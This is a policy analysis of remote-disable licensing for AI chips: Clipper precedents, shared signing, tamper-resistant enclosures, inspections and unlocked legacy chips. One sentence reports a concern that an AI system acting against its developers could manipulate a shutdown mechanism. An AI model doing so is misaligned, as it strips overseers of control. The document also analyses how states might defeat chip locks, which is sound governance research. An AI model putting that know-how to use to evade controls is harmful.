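Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who found its best-known flaw, described how it worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Before a call, the chips exchanged a 128-bit field that contained the call's encryption key, itself encrypted. To recover that key, investigators needed the sending chip's own key, which two agencies held in separate shares. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.

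The chip tested validity with a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed partly from the key. There are only 65,536 such numbers, so a user could try false fields until the chip accepted one. The conversation stayed encrypted, but the police could no longer use the back door. In Blaze's account, the flaw let users shut the government out but gave outsiders no way to listen. This contradicts the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's claim that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door.

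Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners can evade a built-in control than that strangers can hijack one. Clipper also let the government listen to private calls, and a thief who copied the government's database of keys could have done the same. By contrast, a license check reads no data, and the issuer of chip licenses would not need to hold any key to its customers' data.

The comparison with Clipper works better as a commercial warning. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption but offered to let manufacturers export it freely if they used Clipper. CNAS's proposal to reward secure AI chips with access to foreign markets is a similar bargain. The government also agreed to buy many of AT&T's Clipper devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. No other company made a full product, and the government had given up by the end of the 1990s.

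Blaze thought Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, partly because software could by then encrypt a call at almost no cost. AI developers have no substitute for 100,000 chips, so they might accept a control that telephone users refused. He also noted that the police managed without Clipper. In 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence, since they could often get the same information from a computer at one end of the conversation. A regulator who cannot find or enter a data center may have no alternative to disabling the chips remotely.

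### China's questioning of Nvidia

Even a perfectly secure off switch is a problem for a foreign buyer if a rival government controls it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. TRT World reported that the regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

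Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for controlling them remotely, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). The company published its longer statement against kill switches five days after the summons.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the dispute as an early example of the backlash that embedded controls can provoke. The dispute came only weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume. If Nvidia's denial is true, discussion of off switches was enough to cause suspicion. But the summons is weak evidence of what ordinary customers want, because the regulator belongs to a government that is promoting its own chip industry.

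How fear of an off switch affects sales is hard to measure. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. By then Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the best chip it was allowed to ship there, and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. American export controls and Chinese industrial policy also affect those figures, so they don't show how many sales Nvidia lost to that fear. Chinese institutions kept buying restricted Nvidia chips through unofficial channels, which suggests that performance still mattered more to them than the risk of a switch. But those chips had no off switch, so the purchases don't show what buyers would do if they had one.

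CSIS also cites the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying because of rising costs, a wish for strategic autonomy, and fear of American control through its software. CSIS expects intrusive chip controls would help suppliers in Europe and Israel, whose products might seem more neutral even if they were no better.

In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were seeking changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relayed a Politico report. They argued that overly broad restrictions could push China to develop its own chips faster. That is plausible, but both companies have an obvious interest in saying so.

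Nvidia's 2025 statement defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but the company now plans to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds abroad. Profile's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов* reported that Nvidia would also appoint a vice president for global intelligence and national security to work with government bodies. Sales to neoclouds over the next year or two could show whether foreign buyers leave when American oversight becomes a condition of purchase, but not how they would react to an off switch, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip.

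### Coercion by the license issuer

An ordinary export ban stops future shipments, while expiring licenses also give the issuer power over chips the buyer has already paid for. In a trade dispute, a government could shut down an ally's data centers within days by refusing to renew their licenses, and often the threat of doing so would be enough to get its way.

Citizens of the country that issues the licenses also have reason to worry. Anderson and Fuloria noted that Britain planned to route all communication with smart meters through a central government system. Suppliers wanted the off switch mainly for customers who didn't pay their bills. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that a government could also use it to cut power to families who missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat of that. The uses of chip licensing could expand in the same way. A government that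 first used it to stop forbidden training runs could later use it against people who owe taxes or to shut down a newspaper's servers.

Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to governing AI through computing power, warned that such controls could entrench authoritarian governments and that powerful companies might use them against competitors. They also feared that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could manipulate a shutdown mechanism. They concluded that remote disablement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

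### Shared signing

The usual reply to the danger of coercion is to divide the power to sign licenses, so that a chip accepts a license only if enough parties have signed it, each with its own private key. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests this arrangement for an agreement among allied states that make the most advanced chips, and describes it as "akin to distributing a veto". FlexHEG's designers want to extend it to rivals, who would agree on the chip's rules together.

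The number of signatures required determines who can issue a license and who can block one. Suppose five governments hold one key each and the rule requires three signatures. Any three can license a chip over the objections of the other two, or block a license by refusing to sign. If all five must sign, any one government can block every license. The last column of the table assumes that each government is unable to sign 1 percent of the time, independently of the others.

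| Signatures required | Refusals that block a license | Stolen keys needed to forge a license | Chance that too few governments are able to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 |

Requiring more signatures favors safety, because one worried government can halt a dangerous run and a thief has to steal more keys. Requiring fewer lets lawful work continue when some signers are absent or hostile. Three of five is a compromise, but it doesn't protect a government from a bloc of three that wants its chips off. If all five governments stored their keys in the same make of device, one flaw could also disable or expose every key.

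A government can also refuse selectively, because each license names one chip or answers one chip's request. Under the five-signature rule, it could sign for its allies and refuse its rival, although the rival could do the same. The parties could instead sign a single license for everyone's chips, so a government that refused to sign would stop its own chips too. But then they could not stop one illegal data center without stopping all the lawful ones.

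Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. A weapon that stays locked by mistake harms nobody in peacetime. Anderson and Fuloria observed that electricity poses the opposite problem, because the supplier has to be able to turn the meters back on. AI chips pose both problems, since the same type of chip may be training a forbidden model in one building and analyzing hospital scans in another.

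The signers also need to know what they are approving. Developers may regard the size and design of a training run as trade secrets, and every additional government that sees them could leak them. Sastry and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that verify facts about a run without revealing its details, but say this needs more research.

### Lost keys

If an attacker destroyed every key that can sign licenses, the chips would stop permanently once their last licenses ran out. If five governments each held a key, the attacker would need to destroy only three keys when a license requires three signatures, or one when it requires all five. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places and using special hardware to guard the keys. Each backup makes permanent loss less likely but gives thieves another copy to target.

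Whether anyone could replace a lost key depends on the design. In Petrie's firmware scheme, the chipmaker could restore the chips by signing an update that contains a new public key, but this means whoever controls the firmware has more power than the license issuers. In the embedded design, nobody can change the hardwired public keys after manufacture. This protects against tampering but prevents recovery unless the designers included a spare key.

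Anderson and Fuloria proposed a spare key of this kind for meters. A bank vault might hold the private half, and the energy regulator would have to apply to a court to use it. They saw that any rescue key can also spread an attack, because whoever steals it can take over the devices it was meant to save, so they suggested requiring two parties to cooperate in a rescue.

Petrie's paper also suggests giving each batch of chips a different key. If a million chips were split evenly among ten keys, losing one key would stop 100,000 chips instead of all of them. A thief who stole a key could unlock only that batch, though 100,000 H100s are still enough for a forbidden training run.

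### Unanswered questions

Nvidia's statement is mainly about secret back doors and controls that disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It doesn't explain whether a published license check, which receives no shutdown command, would be equally dangerous, or why it would be worse than the firmware signatures Nvidia's customers already depend on. The opponents also offer little for the hardest case, an owner who already has the chips and refuses inspection. CSIS recommends more export-control staff, cooperation with allies and checks on cloud customers, which could reduce smuggling and the misuse of rented chips but would not stop such an owner.

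Supporters have not shown that they can keep lawful users' chips running. Anderson and Fuloria wanted regulators to demand a "safety case" for smart meters that analyzed every way an attack could cut off the supply and how to recover from it. They also wanted the design and test plan open to public review. Petrie's list of attacks and countermeasures begins such an analysis for chips, but it does not estimate how often a working chip would stop by mistake. He also leaves open how the issuer would decide whom to license. Liability could be as hard to settle. A regulator that can stop a hospital's chips may have to pay when it does so in error, and Anderson and Fuloria doubted that regulators would be as keen on control if it came with that responsibility.

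## Whether a state that holds the chips can defeat the lock

An off switch would matter most against a state that already has the chips and refuses inspection. Even if its engineers could unlock one chip in a laboratory, a forbidden training run would take many thousands of unlocked chips that work reliably together. A state that wants to break an agreement without leaving it also has to keep the work secret. So the lock might still prevent the run, or make it very hard to hide.

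### From one chip to 145,000

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a state wants to complete one in 100 days. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. The state would need about 145,000 unlocked chips. A single chip would take nearly 40,000 years to finish the run, and 1,000 chips would take nearly 40 years.

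A team that opens one chip learns how the lock works but gains almost no computing power. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing confidential data might take only one compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. They say that whether a physical attack can reach that scale depends on how often it succeeds, how much equipment the attacker has, and how much time and money each chip takes. They give no figures for an AI chip. To show what an attacker would have to achieve, the table gives the time needed to unlock 145,000 chips at workstations that run day and night.

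| Time per chip | With 100 workstations | With 1,000 workstations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 days | 6 days |
| 1 day | 4 years | 145 days |
| 1 week | 28 years | 2.8 years |

If defeating the lock takes an hour per chip, the lock would delay a state with 100 workstations by two months. If it takes a week per chip, even a state with 1,000 workstations would be delayed by almost three years. The time needed per chip therefore matters more than when the state first unlocks one.

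Ruined chips are less of an obstacle. A state that destroys half of its 200,000 chips while unlocking the rest can still finish the run in 145 days. Cost may not be much of a barrier either. At about $67,500 a chip, the price implied by the Taiwanese smuggling case, 145,000 chips are worth almost $10 billion. An attack that cost $5,000 a chip would add about 7 percent to that. At $100,000 a chip, it would cost more than the chips, but a state under embargo might still pay because it couldn't buy replacements.

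Some restrictions might fail after an attacker compromises far fewer chips. FlexHEG units add up the work in a training run by relying on one another's signed receipts. An attacker who steals one unit's key might be able to sign a total that is too low, and uncompromised units would then use that total in their own counts.

A run of this size is also hard to hide. At 700 watts each, 145,000 chips draw about 100 megawatts, not counting their cooling. Ansari cites research suggesting that electricity use and infrared images could reveal undeclared data centers. But an approved data center full of unlocked chips would look the same by these measures as one where the locks still work, so someone would have to examine the chips.

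### The opponents that designers have in mind

Papers on chip security sometimes seem to disagree because they are about different attackers. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats a state that openly attacks the chips as the "ambitious" case. The goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

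A billion dollars is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but only about $6,900 per chip for 145,000. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations and about four years to complete one of 5 × 10²⁶. Stopping a project of that size would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the design could stop a state with fourteen times as many chips and no need for secrecy.

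Petrie and colleagues wanted FlexHEG to resist tampering even by states. But when they assessed their design, they said it was unclear how hard it would be for a state to defeat, and they didn't know how much it would cost to break each additional unit.

Petrie and Aarne later distinguished attackers by the rule they would be breaking. A company that evades domestic regulation can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. If it openly abandoned the treaty, it might use thousands, and could turn any flaw they found into a routine process for unlocking chips.

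O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to alter it, and tamper-resistant if altering it costs too much for some attackers but not all. The same chip could therefore be tamper-proof under a domestic law that binds companies but only tamper-resistant under a treaty between rival states.

Ansari sorts attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. Companies would mostly exploit weak firmware protection or flaws in the license check. Chipmakers can largely prevent these attacks with features such as signed firmware. Well-funded groups could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can examine and alter a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this thousands of times.

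This conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's view that a state might develop a process for many chips. Both views are expert judgments without a measured cost or time per chip. Going by the table, Ansari would be right if each chip took a week, and Petrie and Aarne if it took an hour.

Some technical trends make the lock easier to defeat, and others make it harder. O'Gara and colleagues report that equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper and more widely available. Meanwhile, chips are becoming more complex and their parts smaller, which makes any given security feature harder to find and change. Petrie thinks the parts of the most advanced chips are already too small for most of the common editing tools, though a state may have better ones.

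### What thousands of security blocks add

Petrie addresses the problem of scale by putting thousands of separate license checks on each chip. Suppose a chip has 10,000 checks, and an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of defeating each one without damaging the chip. The chance of defeating all of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045 percent. Out of 145,000 chips, the attacker would unlock about seven.

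| Success rate for each block | Chips freed, with 1,000 blocks each | Chips freed, with 10,000 blocks each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0043% | practically none |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

With ten times as many blocks, an attacker has to fail about a tenth as often to free the same share of chips. The success rates in the table are only examples, because nobody can measure the real ones until someone builds the blocks.

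The calculation also assumes that one locked or damaged block makes the whole chip useless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is inconsistent on this point. In its introduction the attacker must defeat every block, but in a later passage a majority is enough. An attack that succeeds on each block 99.9 percent of the time leaves an average of ten blocks per chip locked or damaged. Chipmakers already sell large chips with some faulty sections switched off. If a stolen chip could likewise work with up to ten bad blocks, the attacker would free about 58 percent of the chips instead of 0.0045 percent.

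How many faults a chip can tolerate depends on what the blocks control. A block that routes data for the whole chip is harder to do without than one that performs additions in a single section. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure several blocks control every path through it, so that no program can avoid them all.

Ansari instead argues that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist induced errors and avoid leaking information through their power use, and the blocks would need it too. If each block took ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5 percent of the transistors in an H100 instead of 0.5 percent. A chipmaker that wanted to stay at 0.5 percent could fit only 1,000 blocks. An attacker with a 99.9 percent success rate per block would then free 37 percent of the chips.

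### Failures that affect every block

Multiplying the success rates is valid only if the blocks fail independently, but blocks with the same design have the same mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance that the license check contains a flaw that opens every block, the lock has at least a 5 percent chance of failing completely, whether the chip has ten thousand blocks or ten million. The same flaw would defeat the lock on all 145,000 chips at once, as would a stolen signing key.

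Someone at the chip designer or the factory could also add a hidden way to open the blocks. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips, because one change can spread through an entire production run. A treaty could make it easier, because rival states would want a role in designing and manufacturing the hardware so that they could trust it. Petrie and Aarne warn that this role would give those states a chance to introduce subtle weaknesses.

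Inspectors could look for such changes by taking sample chips apart. If every chip contained the same change, they would need to take apart only one, but they would still have to recognize the change among 80 billion transistors. O'Gara and colleagues note that this complexity hinders attackers but also makes hidden changes harder to find.

With FlexHEG, the guarantee processor may be a separate part, so a manufacturer or thief could divert AI chips before anyone adds it. Putting the processor on the AI chip would make this harder. Another option is to pair the two parts cryptographically, so that the AI chip won't run without its own guarantee processor.

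Varying the design from chip to chip, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, limits the damage from a shared flaw. If 200,000 chips were split evenly among five designs, a flaw in one design would free 40,000 chips. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take about a year. Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of block on every chip would give stronger protection, but engineers would have more designs to check, and the mix wouldn't help if the same factory had altered every kind of block.

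### Sealed enclosures

FlexHEG relies on a wall around the chip. Sensors might monitor a mesh of fine conductors in the wall, or how radio waves reflect inside it, and erase the secret keys if they detected a breach. The sensors have to work even when the machine is off or in transit, so the unit needs a battery or other backup power. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a complete loss of power also triggers the erasure, since an attacker might otherwise cut the power first.

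Another option is to derive the secret key from small irregularities in the wall itself, so that anyone who damages the wall also destroys the key. This doesn't require a battery, but Petrie and Aarne caution that generating the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also had active sensors.

Companies already sell protected enclosures for the small processors that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four such devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The rating involves real tests of physical defenses, but it doesn't show whether the devices would withstand a state's laboratories, and states don't usually publish their successful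 attacks.

AI chips are also harder to enclose because they give off much more heat and need much faster connections through the enclosure wall. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimeters of copper would reach about 62°C with the outside at 20°C. Cooling may therefore be manageable, though they calculated this rather than tested it. Their early prototype was meant to demonstrate the concept for less than $5,000 a unit, not to meet all the security requirements. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips.

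A larger enclosure is easier to design but gives an attacker more chips each time one is breached. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips. With one enclosure per rack, a state would have to open about 2,000 enclosures to get 145,000 chips. Technicians would also have to open a whole rack's enclosure to repair one chip.

False alarms also become a serious problem at this scale. If each chip had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, 145,000 chips would produce about four false alarms a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a $67,500 chip, the owner would lose almost $100 million a year. Erasing only the keys would cost less, but it would still interrupt lawful work. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a careful attack.

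Existing chips and servers have weaker protections than any of these designs. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers recovered some of the data that Intel's confidential computing encrypts in memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't claim its version of confidential computing is secure against sophisticated physical tampering either.

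These failures cast doubt on Petrie's earlier firmware license, which would rely on the security features already in the H100. Ansari cites the RAND working paper's finding that those features don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. A firmware lock might stop a smuggler or a cautious company, but would be a poor basis for a treaty with a state that might openly try to break it. The failures don't show that a sealed FlexHEG unit would also fail, because the servers had no such enclosure.

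### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Ansari proposes a different standard for states. If a state can probably open some chips, the hardware should at least retain visible signs of the attack, and inspectors should be able to check for them. This approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident hardware sufficient if an agreement only has to verify how owners have used their chips. A guarantee about future use requires a chip that disables itself before an attacker can remove the restriction. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably simpler and faster to develop, since they need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery.

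A forbidden run is easier to detect because it needs many unlocked chips. If a state has a million declared chips and secretly unlocks 145,000 of them, inspectors who examine 20 chips at random have about a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one unlocked chip. Even if the seals reveal only one in ten opened chips, checking about 205 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching the state. A state that unlocked only 100 chips would probably escape detection, but those chips would need almost 400 years to complete the run.

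Seals can share a flaw, however, just as security blocks can. If the state learned to open and reseal every unit without leaving a trace, inspecting more units wouldn't help. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. They doubt that a state could do this to a large fraction of the chips in a data center unnoticed, and suggest combining several kinds of seal with cameras that record continuously. This is also a judgment, since no one has tried it on a large AI cluster.

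For such a system to work, inspectors would need:

- a register of every chip and its location, so that they can choose chips themselves instead of accepting the ones their hosts offer;
- access at short notice, before the owner can replace or hide altered chips;
- seals with individual features that they can compare with earlier records, and camera footage they can trust;
- permission to take some chips away and destroy them in a laboratory, with a trusted design for comparison;
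- a procedure for repairs and for chips that the owner reports as lost.

Repairs may cause the most trouble in practice. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 145,000 chips would have about 78 interruptions a day. Technicians wouldn't have to open a sealed unit each time, but the owner would often have legitimate reasons to break seals. Inspectors would have to be present for the repairs or require the owner to keep every failed unit for examination.

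Lost chips are easier to deal with. A company might plausibly lose a few dozen, but a state couldn't report 145,000 missing without drawing attention.

Ansari's "currently deployable" rating for physical inspection applies to ordinary visits. Ansari also describes an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A treaty between rivals would need something close to that level, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

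Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that states could not yet reliably verify rules on data-center computation but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would require special verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center, checked by all sides, for analyzing sensitive information without revealing it. Their estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors might then have to cover 145 sites with 1,000 chips each instead of one large cluster.

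Petrie and Aarne argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, as long as most states would lose more by cheating than they would gain. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying its surprise inspections made secret violations less worthwhile. The convention is a poor example because it has no regular inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons program for years after joining. The IAEA is a better precedent because its inspectors make regular visits and keep accounts of nuclear material.

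Inspectors could also catch a violation before the training run begins. If a state had 1,000 workstations and needed a day to unlock each chip, unlocking all 145,000 chips would take 145 days, long enough for four monthly inspections. If each chip took only an hour, the state could finish in six days, between two inspections, and then complete up to about a quarter of the 100-day run before the second. Inspectors therefore need the lock to be slow to break, but it doesn't have to be unbreakable.

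Seals can't restrain a state that expels the inspectors. The outcome then depends on how long the state's engineers need to open enough chips, and no published test on AI chips has measured that.

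## Whether the controls survive from one chip generation to the next

No AI chip on sale today appears to stop working when its license expires, so a licensing scheme would start with an installed base (all the AI chips already sold and in use) that it could not control. A state with enough of these chips could use them instead of breaking the locks on newer ones. Whether that ruins the scheme depends on how fast locked chips outnumber the old ones and on what the old ones can still do.

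### How fast unlocked chips lose their share

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024. At that rate, if every chip sold from today had a lock and none of the older chips failed, unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after 10 months, 19 percent after 24 months and 8 percent after 36.

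More recent estimates, which also cover other chipmakers, are higher. Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity across all major chip designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold growth in the year before November 2026. Epoch AI also reported that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that pace, total capacity will eventually grow at the same pace.

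| Yearly growth in total computing power | Unlocked share after 24 months | After 36 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (a slump in sales) | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.3-fold | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 2.6-fold | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 3.3-fold | 9% | 3% | 1% |

A treaty could itself cause such a slump, since Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limits on chip production as well as licensing. These limits would reduce the computing power available for forbidden runs, but old unlocked chips would make up a larger share of it for longer.

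Nvidia's sales history provides a rough check on the model. Nvidia began shipping its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in late 2022. If Hopper chips had been the first with locks, the two generations before them would still have made up 23 percent of Nvidia's total at the end of 2024, based on figures from Epoch AI. That is slightly more than the model's 19 percent, partly because Nvidia kept selling older A100 chips through 2023. Hopper sales also overlapped with those of the next generation. Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, and Epoch AI noted that their sales rose in the quarter after the company had called the move to Hopper's successor "nearly complete". A law would therefore have to require the lock on every chip sold, including older designs.

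### What the remaining chips can do

Unlocked chips lose share only because companies keep buying new, locked ones. The unlocked chips keep their computing power until they fail or their owners retire them. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and all of those chips would remain unlocked if locks became universal on new chips in January 2027. They could fill nearly 160 clusters of 145,000 H100 equivalents, each able to finish a forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

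Old chips would also become more useful, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency tripled each year, one old chip could after three years do the work that took 27 at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such progress to make any fixed limit on training outdated.

Threefold is close to the well-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, so the current rate could lie outside that range. The table applies these rates to the 145,000-chip run.

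| Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain | Gain after three years | H100s needed after three years for an equally capable model in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 24,400 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 6,400 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 27-fold | 5,400 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147-fold | 990 |

Some of these gains may not reach old chips. Newer chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and a training method that relies on such numbers will run poorly on a chip that can't use them. Companies also keep some methods secret.

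Whether the leftover chips are a serious problem depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If the danger is that one state gets far ahead of the others, the share of computing power matters most, because owners of locked chips benefit from better methods too. The largest data center's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, an unlocked cluster that matched the record when it was built would have about 3 percent of the record capacity three years later. But if the danger is a model that can help design a biological weapon, the absolute amount of computing power matters. The model remains just as dangerous when others have better ones, and each year more owners of unlocked chips could train it.

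A treaty could respond by lowering its limit. At a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three years to block the same models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier test results with less computation, and that it leave a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise. But lower limits would affect more lawful users. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to stop attacks using small AI systems would disrupt much academic and business work. Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations, because the largest training runs keep growing.

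An owner of unlocked chips might not have to train a model from scratch. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it, according to a figure Ansari cites. One percent of the 5 × 10²⁶ run would take 100 days on 1,450 H100s. Anyone can copy an openly released model, and its developer can't recall it, so a lock on new chips doesn't prevent people from adapting one on old chips.

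### How long AI chips last

AI chips don't wear out fast enough to solve the problem. Meta's Llama 3 run suggests the highest plausible failure rate. If each of the 466 interruptions in 54 days had destroyed one of the 16,000 chips, Meta would have lost about 20 percent of its chips a year, leaving about half after three years. The real losses were surely much lower, since software faults and planned maintenance also caused interruptions, and many hardware faults are repairable. Even at 20 percent a year, if efficiency tripled every year, the chips that survived three years would have about 14 times the useful computing power of the original group.

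Old generations also stay in use for a long time. Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the peak capacity of Nvidia's Volta chips, which date from 2017, remained at the end of 2024. The estimate is not based on a survey of working machines, so it is weak evidence of how often chips fail, but it suggests that a scheme should account for unlocked chips lasting seven years or more.

Most commercial owners retire chips because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Based on Epoch AI's data, an A100 provides about a third of an H100's computing power and draws 400 watts instead of 700, so the same work takes about 1.8 times as much electricity. A cluster of A100s equal to 145,000 H100s would need about 460,000 chips and 184 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is expensive for a company, but a state that can't get new chips might accept it. An owner who retires a chip may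 also sell it to a buyer the regulator may know less about.

### Ways to cover chips already sold

A firmware update is the only proposed remedy that could add a license check to an old chip. Petrie thought the H100 could receive such an update within a year. He designed the license so that the same file would work on later chips with stronger hardware locks, so a regulator could keep using one approval process. He wasn't sure that the signed reports from existing chips include the rollback counter, which shows that an owner can't go back to the old firmware. He hoped manufacturers could add the counter to the reports if it was missing.

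The update would have to reach only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five would probably comply with a law in the countries where they do most of their business. But Petrie's evidence is only about Nvidia's H100, and the five companies also use chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60 percent of total computing power. To cover the rest, each of the other designers would need to write its own update, provided its chips have the necessary security features.

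Even if all five companies updated every chip they own, the other owners would still hold 29 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their rated computing power. The other owners' share would be at least 4.3 million, enough for 30 clusters of 145,000 each.

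For those chips, a government could begin with a register, which wouldn't stop any chip by itself but would show inspectors where to look. Registering new chips is fairly easy because, by Ansari's count, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. For old chips, officials would have to start from sales records and trace any resales. Satellite images can help find undeclared chips in large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Intelligence agencies could probably find more, but chips in small or shared buildings are harder to see.

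A government could also buy old chips back. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100 and H200 chips sold by the end of 2024, at around $25,000 each. Buying them all at that price would cost about $90 billion, or $18 billion if their value had fallen by four fifths. By then, though, better training methods would have made each chip more useful for a forbidden run. A buyback would mostly attract owners who no longer needed their chips. A state saving chips for a secret project wouldn't sell them unless a treaty required it and inspectors could check that none were missing.

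Supervised storage would cost less, since the chips would still belong to the owner, who could get them back if the treaty ended. Inspectors would seal the servers in a warehouse and count them regularly. This works on any chip, whatever its security features, because a chip without power can't train a model. But the owner couldn't use the stored chips, so a more attractive version would let them run in a data center where inspectors could monitor the power supply and the network. Both storage and supervised operation fail if the state expels the inspectors, because the chips have no built-in lock.

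### Chipmakers outside the scheme

Every estimate so far assumes that all new chips have locks. A chipmaker whose government rejects the scheme could keep selling chips without locks. The most important example is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

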